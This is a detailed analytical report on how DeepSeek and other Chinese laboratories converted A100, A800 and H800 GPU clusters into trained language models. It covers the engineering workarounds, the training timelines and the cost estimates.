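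This method roughly halves the traffic through the expansion slots and leaves the GPUs' computing units free for the next part of the calculation. In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved data between servers at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's program. HFReduce also halved the training time of an image-recognition model. An and colleagues write that it was fast enough for the models High-Flyer was training then, so the engineers left out direct links to save money and avoid faults.

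The engineers had kept the option of adding links between GPUs, and they did so when they began to train large language models. They joined neighbouring cards in pairs with connectors called NVLink bridges. Each pair gained a 600 GB/s link, as fast as in Nvidia's server, but a GPU still had no direct link to the other six. The engineers also adapted HFReduce so that each pair combined its corrections before sending them to the processor, which raised the speed between servers to more than 10 GB/s.

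The engineers also had to write software that could split one model across many GPUs. One method, tensor parallelism, divides the work of a single layer between GPUs. It requires so much communication that it became practical only between the bridged pairs. Another, pipeline parallelism, gives each GPU a different group of layers, and data passes from one GPU to the next. With this method, eight GPUs would normally have competed for one network card. The engineers avoided this by assigning the GPUs in a server to different copies of the model and staggering when they sent data.

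High-Flyer had some of this software before very large models required it. High-Flyer's *haiscale*, a guide to its library for parallel training, uses GPT-2 Medium as its test model, a language model with about 350 million parameters that fits easily on one A100. Training a model a hundred times larger required more than running the same program on more GPUs.

The altered cluster could train a medium-sized language model at a normal speed. An and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. With 512 GPUs, each training step covered about 8.4 million tokens and took 9.7 seconds. Each GPU was therefore performing about 131 trillion useful operations per second by the six-operations formula, a utilisation of 42 percent, which is well within the usual range.

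This test used only a twentieth of the cluster, and efficiency fell as the engineers added GPUs. With 64 GPUs, the same calculation gives 51 percent. DeepSeek's own 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model ran about 12 times as fast on 640 GPUs as on 40, compared with 16 times under perfect scaling. These results date from 2024, so the software may have been slower when DeepSeek trained its first models.

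### From the first hires to the first models

Liang told 于 that High-Flyer began hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. The firm announced on 11 April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. By then the initial team was in place, including some people on loan from High-Flyer. Liang valued ability over experience, and filled most core technical jobs with people who had graduated in the past two years. DeepSeek became a separate company on 17 July.

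DeepSeek's first models, the DeepSeek-Coder family, came out on 2 November 2023. They were built to write computer code, had between 1.3 billion and 33 billion parameters, and were trained on 2 trillion tokens. In the tests reported in *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the largest version beat every other open model. After post-training, it also beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of the tests, but not the stronger GPT-4. DeepSeek's first general language model, DeepSeek LLM, followed on 29 November in versions with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. These were strong open models, but not frontier models.

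Guo and colleagues used both an A100 cluster and an H800 cluster for DeepSeek-Coder, but did not specify which one trained each version. Their A100s were already connected in pairs, so the engineers had installed at least some of the bridges by the autumn of 2023. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also describes using both types of chip for the mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek released in January 2024.

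The evidence for DeepSeek LLM is less direct. An and colleagues list it among the models whose training Fire-Flyer 2 supports, but they also list DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. "Supports" may therefore mean only that the A100s ran some of the smaller experiments. If DeepSeek trained the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM mostly on H800s, the model's release date is a poor measure of how long the A100s took to become useful.

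But the A100s could have trained these models in a reasonable time. At 35 percent utilisation, 2,000 of them, a fifth of Fire-Flyer 2, would have needed about three weeks to train the largest DeepSeek-Coder and about six weeks to train the 67-billion-parameter model, each on 2 trillion tokens.

### A late decision or a slow rebuild?

High-Flyer's conversion time is anywhere from 3½ months to almost three years, depending on the starting point.

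| The clock starts at | Time to DeepSeek-Coder | Time to DeepSeek LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 built (some time in 2021) | 22 to 34 months | 23 to 35 months |
| First hiring (about December 2022) | 11 months | 12 months |
| Public announcement (11 April 2023) | just under 7 months | 7½ months |
| DeepSeek becomes a company (17 July 2023) | 3½ months | 4½ months |

The first row assumes that all the chips arrived in 2021, as 于 describes. They may have come in stages, because one count from 2022 lists 5,000 A100s in 625 servers, half the cluster's final size. If the other half arrived just before the August 2022 ban, DeepSeek-Coder was released about 14 months later.

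The date of the first hiring is the best marker of the decision, because the April announcement came after months of recruitment and perhaps other preparation. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on public code collections created before February 2023, which suggests, but does not prove, that someone was gathering data well before April. DeepSeek therefore probably needed closer to 11 months than seven to build a language model after deciding to do so.

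If High-Flyer completed the cluster in mid-2021, DeepSeek-Coder came 28 months later, and High-Flyer hired nobody for the project in about the first 17 of those months. That share falls to half if the cluster was ready only at the end of 2021, and rises to two-thirds if it was ready at the start. Hardware problems can hardly explain this part of the delay, because High-Flyer did not yet have a team to train a large language model. An and colleagues likewise describe adding the bridges in response to demand for language models, not as the end of a long struggle to get the cluster working.

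The rebuild must fit into the remaining 11 months, along with hiring, gathering data, small experiments, the main training runs and post-training. Much of this work could overlap. Researchers could clean data or test small models while technicians installed bridges, and they could also use a second cluster of H800s. The rebuild may still have delayed the model by a few months, but the published dates rule out a delay of a year or more.

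High-Flyer's original purpose made the rebuild necessary. A company that had planned to train large language models in 2021 would probably have paid for better connections from the start and accepted fewer GPUs. High-Flyer needed the alterations partly because it decided late to train language models, and a buyer of ordinary language-model servers would not have to repeat them.

An earlier decision might not have produced an equally good model 17 months earlier. DeepSeek LLM closely follows the design of Meta's LLaMA, which came out in February 2023. Liang expected both big companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024, because the methods were available in published papers and code. A team that started in 2021 would have had to work out more of the method itself, while DeepSeek could use research that other laboratories did in the meantime.

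Liang also chose a slower route than he had to. He told Yu that copying an existing model would take only a few training attempts, but DeepSeek wanted to do research, which meant many more experiments and comparisons. The 11 months also include this work.

### What the team learned before it built language models

The GPUs were in use during these years. High-Flyer let outside users apply for accounts and computing time on its cloud platform, and it gave them its own tools for loading data and training models on many GPUs. Its engineers therefore had to keep the cluster running for other people's work as well as their own.

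High-Flyer's engineers wrote a scheduling system that could interrupt one job to make room for another. Each job had to save its progress when signalled and later resume from there. An and colleagues credit this system with keeping the cluster 99 percent utilised. The figure presumably means that almost every GPU had a job assigned to it, since no training run comes near 99 percent of a chip's peak speed.

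Being able to stop and restart is just as useful when a GPU fails during a long training run. High-Flyer's system usually saves a model's progress every five minutes, so a failure loses little work. Saving takes only seconds because the engineers built their own file system, which spreads data over 180 storage servers and can read 8 terabytes per second. Early versions of the file system and HFReduce date from 2019 and 2020, before Fire-Flyer 2 existed.

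Between October 2023 and March 2024, the engineers recorded 292 memory and network faults, more than one a day. They also found GPUs that made calculation errors without reporting them, which could ruin a training run. Their software tests every server weekly to catch such problems early and removes faulty ones.

The bridges caused 5,521 of the 12,970 GPU errors that the engineers logged in a year. Most of the others probably came from mistakes in users' programs, and only 335 indicated other GPU faults. The engineers had originally left out direct links partly to keep the cluster stable, and these errors suggest they had good reason.

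DeepSeek inherited High-Flyer's people as well as its software. Five of the 13 people who wrote the DeepSeek-Coder paper, including Liang, also co-wrote the paper on Fire-Flyer 2. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's computing power and engineers gave it half of what it needed. A new laboratory that received 10,000 GPUs in 2023 would not have started with such a team, so an estimate based on DeepSeek's 11 months may be too optimistic for a buyer with no experience of running a large cluster.

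The team had also learned to work with slow connections before it used the H800. Its A100s were linked only in pairs, whereas Dai and colleagues describe H800 servers in which all eight GPUs are linked, so even the H800's reduced links were better than what the team had used before.

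## How did DeepSeek turn H800s into DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. If it bought its H800s lawfully, that was between 14 and 21 months after it acquired them. Training took about eight weeks. Much of the remaining time seems to have gone into research and an intermediate model, DeepSeek-V2. The H800's slow links made extra work for the engineers, but the published figures suggest that the links lengthened the training run by a few weeks at most.

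### Fourteen to 21 months

Nvidia launched the H800 in March 2023, 21 months before V3 came out, and could no longer deliver it after October 2023, 14 months before. The time from delivery to V3's release was therefore between 14 and 21 months. A range of 14 to 18 months is more likely, because Nvidia had few H800s to deliver before about June 2023.

No public source gives DeepSeek's delivery dates. Jiang reports in *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips* that DeepSeek and High-Flyer stockpiled H800s before the ban. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that the 512 H800s used to train DeepSeek's next model, R1, arrived before the restrictions took effect. These chips were probably in the same cluster as V3's, although CTV News reported that US officials allege DeepSeek also had H100s.

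DeepSeek had some H800s running long before it trained V3. Two papers from January 2024, by Guo et al. and Dai et al., describe a working H800 cluster. That was ten months after the chip's launch and three months after the cut-off. Neither paper gives the cluster's size, so it may have been smaller than the one used to train V3.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active per token) | Months since H800 launch | Months since cut-off |
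|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 16 billion (about 3 billion) | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion) | 14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 21 | 14 |

DeepSeek may have trained the first of these models on A100s, but it trained V2 on H800s. A lawful buyer therefore took 7 to 14 months to go from H800s to a large language model, at least half a year less than it took to reach V3.

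V3 counts as a frontier model because it was close to the best ordinary chatbots of its time, though it was well behind the best reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its later R1 model, compares V3 with the leading American models of late 2024. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, V3 scored 88.5 percent, against 88.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1, between GPT-4o at 49.9 and Claude at 65.0. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7.

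### Eight weeks of training

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s:

2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,301 hours ≈ 54 days

Post-training, and extra training to handle longer texts, brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days.

The cluster's measured speed implies the same training time. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day while training V3, and at that rate V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take 54 days. The match is so close that either the run lost almost no time to faults, or DeepSeek calculated the GPU-hours from the speed and left out interruptions. If it left them out, the run took somewhat longer than 54 days, though probably not months longer.

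The same 2,048 GPUs, running continuously from the October 2023 cut-off until V3's release, would have supplied about 21 million GPU-hours. The reported training used about 13 percent of that. DeepSeek may also have had many more chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s, which it shared with High-Flyer for trading, research and serving models. On that estimate, V3's training used less than 3 percent of the available H800 time.

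V3's training compute follows from its 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours and averaged about 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This excludes the work of comparing tokens with one another. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 38.9 percent, or 43.7 percent if they also count comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not need.

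Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives a much lower utilisation, about 23 percent, because it measures against the chip's faster 8-bit peak. It also assumes DeepSeek had the slower plug-in version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster server version, whose higher peak would lower the figure to about 17 percent. Measured against the 16-bit peak, V3's run was about as efficient as other large runs of the period, despite the H800's slower links.

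According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, V3's base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, has a knowledge cut-off of July 2024. If DeepSeek assembled the data before it started training, the main run began between July and the end of October, the latest that a 57-day run could start and still finish before the release. That is 9 to 12 months after the last lawful H800 deliveries. DeepSeek could have started as early as May if it added newer text during the run.

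### DeepSeek-V2 as a test of the design

DeepSeek developed V3's design in stages, releasing models along the way. It tested a new kind of mixture-of-experts model in DeepSeekMoE, then combined it in V2 with a method for compressing the model's working memory. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists an updated version, V2.5, released in September 2024.

V3 kept both main parts of V2's design. It is almost three times as large as V2 but needs only about 1.6 times as much computing per token. DeepSeek could therefore plan V3 using evidence from V2, which has more than 200 billion parameters. This lowered the risk that an expensive training run would fail.

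Zhao and colleagues describe DeepSeek testing individual techniques with the same caution. The researchers tried each one extensively on small models, made a few adjustments on a large one, then combined everything in a single full run. Testing every combination at full size would have cost too much. They tested 8-bit training on versions of V2 with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, so they must have finished this work after settling V2's design.

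Some of the research was inherently slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that a team took several months to develop the memory compression. DeepSeek could have done much of this work on A100s or rented chips, so the time it took is weak evidence of how hard the H800 was to use.

DeepSeek might have finished a simpler model sooner, but it would have been weaker for the same amount of computing. In early tests, Dai and colleagues found that a 145-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 67-billion-parameter model while using 28.5 percent of the computing. If the saving were the same at V3's size, an equally good ordinary model would have needed about six months on the same 2,048 chips. This extrapolates far beyond the tests, but it suggests that the shorter training run made up for part of the time DeepSeek spent on research.

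### Routing tokens to experts

A language model is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a second part, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, the second part is one large network that handles every token. In most of V3's layers, it is 257 much smaller networks, called experts.

For each token, a small component called a router scores 256 of these experts and picks the best eight. The remaining expert, the shared one, processes every token. The layer then adds up the results:

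output = input + shared expert's result + weighted sum of the eight chosen experts' results

The weights depend on the router's scores. The other 248 experts are not used for that token, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Earlier mixture-of-experts models often had only 8 or 16 experts per layer and chose one or two for each token. Dai and colleagues argued that with so few experts, each has to learn too many unrelated things, so they divided the experts into smaller ones and chose more of them. Choosing two experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing eight out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion, for the same amount of arithmetic. The shared expert learns what most tokens need, so the others do not each have to learn it.

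If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the rest learn little, and the GPUs that hold the popular ones fall behind. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for uneven choices, but warned that too strong a penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek developed a way to balance the load mostly without such a penalty.

These savings in arithmetic do not depend on the type of chip, but they require more communication between GPUs, because a token's chosen experts are usually on other GPUs. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement that spreads each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Every token has to travel to its experts and back in each of these layers.

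In practice, an H800 can send about 160 GB/s to other GPUs in its server, but only about 40 GB/s over the network to other servers. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then carry it to the right GPUs. The limit reduces the maximum number of network crossings per token from eight, when each of its eight experts is in a different server, to four.

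This rule would also have helped on H100 servers, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a response to the H800. An H100 server with the same network cards has the same bottleneck, and its internal links are about nine times as fast as its network on paper, compared with four times for the H800. DeepSeek might have chosen a different limit for the H100, however.

### Compressing the attention memory

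When a model writes an answer, it relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. This store grows with the length of the conversation and can fill much of a GPU's memory.

V3 compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers and stores only that list. During training, the model learns how to compress them. DeepSeek calls the method multi-head latent attention.

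| Model | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

The per-token figures come from Zhao and colleagues. A single long conversation that needs 52 GB would take up most of an H800's 80 GB, before counting the model. If each conversation needs only 7 GB, the same memory can hold several, which makes each one cheaper to serve.

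This method mainly helps after training, when people use the model, so DeepSeek did not need it to train on H800s. It saves memory on any chip, including the H100. Patel and colleagues write that it caught the attention of many leading American laboratories.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles a Hopper chip's peak speed and halves the memory and network bandwidth each number needs. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, because eight bits can represent only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The small rounding errors can build up over a long training run.

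DeepSeek reduced the errors by scaling numbers in small groups. If a thousand numbers share one scale and one of them is very large, the rest are rounded to just a few of the available values. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters its own scale, so an unusually large number affects only the others in its group or block. It also kept the more sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats.

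The H800 made 8-bit training harder because its fast 8-bit units round off too much when they add up many products, and they cannot apply the separate scales themselves. The engineers had to move partial results to slower units on the chip, which used up some of the time they had saved. In tests, 8-bit training reduced the models' accuracy by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training, according to Zhao and colleagues.

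The total speedup was less than twofold. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explains that developers convert only some of a model's numbers to 8 bits.

Training with 8-bit numbers is the clearest case of DeepSeek having to learn a new chip, because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. DeepSeek could instead have trained V3 with 16-bit numbers on the same H800s, but more slowly. An H100 has the same 8-bit units and the same problems, so a laboratory without export restrictions would have faced the same choice. Patel and colleagues say that leading American laboratories had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

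### Working around the slow links

Training V3 takes more than 10,000 GB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, so the engineers had to spread the work over at least 135 H800s. They could divide it in several ways, but the H800's links made one of them unattractive.

Tensor parallelism splits single layers between GPUs, so it needs very fast links. DeepSeek's software already supported it, and Guo and colleagues list it among the methods they used for DeepSeek-Coder. But Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it when training V3 because the H800's reduced link bandwidth made it inefficient.

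DeepSeek instead spread the experts over many GPUs and used pipeline parallelism, which causes less traffic because each group of GPUs sends results only when it finishes its own layers. Pipeline parallelism leaves some GPUs idle, because the last group must wait for the first data to reach it and the first group must later wait for corrections to come back.

The engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe to reduce the waiting. It cuts the data into small batches and feeds them into the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU can work on two batches at different stages. While one batch's tokens travel to their experts, the GPU does calculations for the other batch, and then the two swap roles. If calculating and sending take about the same time, the GPU rarely has to wait for the network.

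Even with DualPipe, Zhao and colleagues found that the GPUs were idle for about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step because of gaps in the pipeline. Communication also took up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, which could not do calculations for the model while they were sending and forwarding data.

Each server had eight network cards, one for each GPU, which Zhao and colleagues say compensated for the slower links. Each GPU could therefore send up to 50 GB/s to other servers, compared with about 3 GB/s in High-Flyer's A100 cluster. But this was fairly normal equipment, as Nvidia's own A100 server already had nine network cards.

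DeepSeek also tried a new number format to shrink the traffic further. The format worked well in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, but converting numbers to and from it could have added 50 to 100 percent to the communication work, so the engineers dropped it.

### What the H800's limits forced

Only the last of the techniques in this table was mainly a response to the H800.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Role of the H800's slower links |
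|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | Arithmetic | None; the design needs more communication |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Small; the network is equally slow with H100s |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory when serving users | None |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Small; it also reduces traffic |
| Overlapping communication and calculation | Waiting time | Made it more valuable |
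| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside servers | Main reason |

Later use of the model supports this reading. *DeepSeek-V3*, a 2026 series of performance analyses, calls V3 an unusually clean example of a mixture-of-experts model, with very few features that now look dated. It also notes that MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware, has added V3 as a large-scale pre-training test. V3 would be an odd choice for comparing new chips if its design made sense only on a restricted one. This evidence applies more to the model's structure than to the communication software that DeepSeek wrote for the H800.

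The slow links cannot have lengthened the main run by much. If full-speed links had raised utilisation from 35 to 50 percent, the top of the usual range, the run would have taken about 38 days instead of 54.

Writing the software took extra time, and DeepSeek has not said how much. But it had already trained V2, with 236 billion parameters, on H800s by May 2024, so its engineers had solved the basic problem of running a large mixture-of-experts model on these links at least seven months before V3 came out. They could also improve the software while other researchers prepared data and tested 8-bit training.

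The number of chips may have mattered more than the links between them. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. With eight times as many chips and perfect scaling, the main run would have taken about a week, saving less than seven weeks out of 14 months or more. More chips would also have let DeepSeek run more experiments at once and test more ideas at full size. That could have shortened the research too, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

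Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had 10,000 H800s, which complicates this explanation. If they are right, the two companies had enough chips for a larger cluster, but had spread them over several sites and used them for other work.

### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. That is an estimate of the rental cost, not of what DeepSeek actually spent. Buying the chips cost far more. Even at the $10,000 to $15,000 that Chinese companies paid for each less powerful A800, the 2,048 H800s would have cost between $20 million and $31 million, excluding servers and networking.

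DeepSeek cautioned that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. Patel and colleagues note that it also omits salaries and the cost of gathering data, and they estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. That total includes chips used for many purposes, so the full cost of V3 lies somewhere between the two figures.

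The $5.576 million covers 57 days of computing and leaves out research that took up much of the year before. A laboratory that copied V3's published design could skip a large part of that research, but it would still need engineers who could make the design run on its own cluster.

DeepSeek needed far less time to train R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025. This took two further training runs on 512 H800s, one of 198 hours and one of about 80 hours.

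## How quickly did other Chinese laboratories use their chips?

Three Chinese laboratories besides DeepSeek published enough about their hardware to estimate how long they took to turn chips into models. Two released models with up to 13 billion parameters within a year of the A800's launch. The third released a model ten times as large about three months after it got access to a cluster of A100s. None of these was a frontier model. ByteDance had a much larger cluster working by September 2023, but it has not named the models it trained there.

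| Model | Developer | Chips | Main training | Release | Chips arrived between | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 768 A100s | 58 days | August 2022 | May 2020 and April 2022 | 3 to 27 months |
| Baichuan 2 (7B and 13B) | Baichuan | 1,024 A800s | about 20 days (calculated) | September 2023 | November 2022 and August 2023 | 1 to 10 months |
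| Skywork-13B | Kunlun | 512 A800s | 39 days | October 2023 | November 2022 and September 2023 | 1 to 11 months |

The arrival dates are the earliest and latest possible for each chip. The earliest is the date Nvidia launched the chip, and the latest is the last date that left enough time to finish the training run before the model's release. For GLM-130B, the latest is the day the researchers got access to the cluster.

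The upper ends of the two A800 ranges are probably too high, because the first large batches of A800s may have arrived only after January 2023. If they arrived in February, Baichuan took at most seven months and Kunlun at most eight.

### GLM-130B: three months with the cluster, eight with the project

GLM-130B has the best-documented timeline because its developers published a month-by-month list of what went wrong. According to *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing conceived the project in December 2021. They wanted to build a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters that anyone could download, but at first they could not find an organisation to pay for it.

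On 26 April 2022 the start-up Zhipu AI gave the researchers it worked with 60 days' use of 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100s each. They tested the cluster for about a week, started training on 6 May and finished on 3 July. A blog post introduced the model on 4 August, 100 days after they got access.

They could start so soon because they had already spent four months trying and failing to train the model on other machines. Their first attempt, in January, used a small number of sponsored GPUs. Zeng and colleagues write that they had significantly underestimated the difficulty of training a model of this size, which was quite different from training one with 10 billion parameters. More than 30 trials at the larger scale failed.

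Few of these problems were specific to the A100. In many trials the model's error rate, which should fall steadily, shot up and never came back down. One trial failed after a week because different parts of the model were receiving mismatched data. The team also could not resume a run exactly where it had stopped, because the program that supplied the text did not save its place.

The team also made training less stable by choosing a 16-bit number format whose narrow range makes very large values overflow. The A100 supports another 16-bit format with a much wider range, which the developers of the similarly sized BLOOM model used. The Tsinghua team rejected it because it needed about 15 percent more memory in their tests and did not work on some other GPUs. They eventually stabilised the run by doing one sensitive calculation with 32-bit numbers and shrinking the corrections to the model's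 first layer.

The researchers were short of chips and still looking for a cluster in March, so they tried several platforms, including Chinese chips from Huawei, Hygon and Sunway. They had to adapt their code to each one, and some platforms ran certain operations very slowly. A laboratory that already owned enough A100s could have avoided this extra work.

GLM-130B's final training run took 58 days to process 400 billion tokens. At the reported utilisation of 32.5 percent, the 768 GPUs would have needed about 46 days, so the team lost about a fifth of its time, presumably in large part to the repeated hardware failures that Zeng and colleagues mention.

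GLM-130B took eight months from the first idea, compared with the 11 months between DeepSeek's first hiring and its first model. It matched OpenAI's GPT-3 in an independent comparison in November 2022, according to *ChatGLM* (2024), Zhipu's account of its later models. But GPT-3 was by then more than two years old, and GLM-130B was not close to the best models of 2022. The chat version went online on 14 March 2023, seven months after the original release, which was longer than the researchers took to train the model once they had the chips.

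### Two small models on A800s

Baichuan, a Chinese start-up, used 1,024 A800s to train a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens each. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao et al., 2023) reports that each GPU performed more than 180 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the larger model would take about 13 days on the whole cluster and the smaller one about seven. The real runs may have been longer, because other users and projects shared the GPUs and Baichuan's software changed the number of machines in a run as they became free.

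The internet company Kunlun trained Skywork-13B on 512 A800s. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a speed of 1,873 tokens per second for each GPU, at which the model's 3.2 trillion tokens would take 38.6 days. The paper gives the training time as 39 days, so either the run lost almost no time to interruptions or the figure excludes them.

Kunlun had planned to stop training at 2 trillion tokens, but the model was still improving, so the team added another trillion. That took about 12 of those 39 days.

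The A800's slower links did little to slow training in either case. Kunlun reported a utilisation of 56.5 percent, or about 47 percent by the simpler six-operations formula. Baichuan's 180 trillion operations per second are 58 percent of the chip's peak, if the figure counts only useful work. Kunlun's model was small enough to divide between two GPUs, so its engineers could avoid tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links. Baichuan used tensor parallelism within each server and still reached a high speed.

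Both laboratories also needed little preliminary research, because they borrowed most of their designs. Kunlun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, one using an older GPT design and the other using the design of Meta's LLaMA. The LLaMA design did better, so Kunlun adopted it with a few changes. At the speed of the main run, both tests together would have taken the cluster less than three days.

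Baichuan trained a series of models with between 10 million and 3 billion parameters to predict how well its full-sized models would perform. Yang and colleagues report that the predictions were accurate. The largest of these test models would have taken about a day to train on the full cluster.

Kunlun may not have used its A800s for language models as soon as they arrived. Its training text ends on 30 June 2023. If the team collected all of it before training, the main run started between July and late September, at least seven months after the A800's launch. The run could have started earlier if the team added the newest text only in the third trillion tokens, for which it brought in new sources.

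Neither company came close to the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Skywork-13B scored 62.1 percent and the larger Baichuan 2 model scored 59.2 percent. Yang and colleagues measured 83.9 percent for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

01.AI's Yi-34B, also from 2023, was stronger, scoring 76.3 percent on the same test. It isn't in the table because *Yi* (2024) gives neither the type nor the number of GPUs. 01.AI may have rented some of its computing power, since its software scheduled jobs across several clouds and resized training runs to fit the available GPUs. The start-up produced the model within about nine months of its founding.

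### ByteDance's 10,000-GPU cluster

ByteDance had far more hardware than these laboratories. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in September 2023 the company's largest cluster for language models contained more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs, and that it was building large clusters of Hopper GPUs. If the Ampere GPUs were A800s, ByteDance had the cluster running within ten months of the chip's launch, but if they were A100s, some could have been more than three years old.

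The company probably owned more GPUs than the 10,000 the Financial Times reported that August. Jiang and colleagues tested their software on 12,288 GPUs at once and mention several other clusters.

The MegaScale paper compares the software with Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source program for training large models. Both programs trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, on clusters of various sizes.

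| GPUs | Utilisation with Megatron-LM | Utilisation with MegaScale | Time for 300 billion tokens with Megatron-LM | Time with MegaScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.0% | 65.3% | 88.4 days | 70.9 days |
| 3,072 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 8.0 days | 6.5 days |
| 12,288 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 2.4 days | 1.8 days |

Utilisation falls as the cluster grows because each GPU has less to calculate before it must exchange results with the others. The smallest test also used less data per step because of memory limits. On 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, the standard software. A company without ByteDance's engineers could therefore still have used such a cluster, but a run that takes 60 days with MegaScale would have taken about 80.

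Some of the gain came from changing the model. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, the engineers added their improvements one at a time and raised utilisation from 47.7 to 65.3 percent. Overlapping calculation and communication contributed 6.2 percentage points. Another 5.6 points came from a design that runs two parts of each layer at the same time and limits how much preceding text is used to process each token. A training method that allows larger batches added 3 points, and faster code for individual operations accounted for most of the rest. The engineers tested the changes on a 13-billion-parameter model and found that it learned no worse.

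ByteDance also had to fix problems that barely affect smaller clusters. Before training starts, the GPUs have to form groups that will exchange data. With the standard method, this took more than 17 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, and engineers had to wait after every restart or small code change. They cut the setup time to under five seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs.

The cluster was powerful enough to train a frontier model. At the speed that Jiang and colleagues measured, 12,288 GPUs could have done all the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about 18 days. A mixture-of-experts model like V3 needs more communication between GPUs, so training it would have taken longer. At half the speed, it would have taken about five weeks. ByteDance had this capacity more than a year before DeepSeek released V3.

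Jiang and colleagues describe a run of several weeks in which ByteDance used more than 10,000 GPUs to train a model with "hundreds of billions of parameters" on several trillion tokens. If the model had at least 200 billion parameters, used all of them for every token and trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, the run took at least 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or at least 70 percent of the figure for V3. The paper does not give the model's name or test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how good the model was.

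### What failures and slow machines cost

The run on more than 10,000 GPUs restarted over 100 times. ByteDance's software found and fixed more than 90 percent of the faults automatically. It detected a fault and tested the machines in less than ten minutes on average, and the run then recovered its lost progress within 15 minutes. At 25 minutes each, 100 restarts would take less than two days. Jiang and colleagues report that the cluster made progress for over 90 percent of the run.

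Slow machines were harder to find than broken ones. In a large training run, every GPU has to wait for the slowest at each step, so one slow server can delay the whole run. ByteDance noticed that identical runs reached different speeds, but tests of individual GPUs showed nothing unusual. It then wrote a tool to time each stage of the calculation on every machine. About 0.5 percent of the machines were much slower than the rest, which would be around eight servers in a 12,288-GPU cluster. Some took 10 percent longer to do the same work. Removing the slow machines raised utilisation by only about 0.7 percent, but made the training speed predictable.

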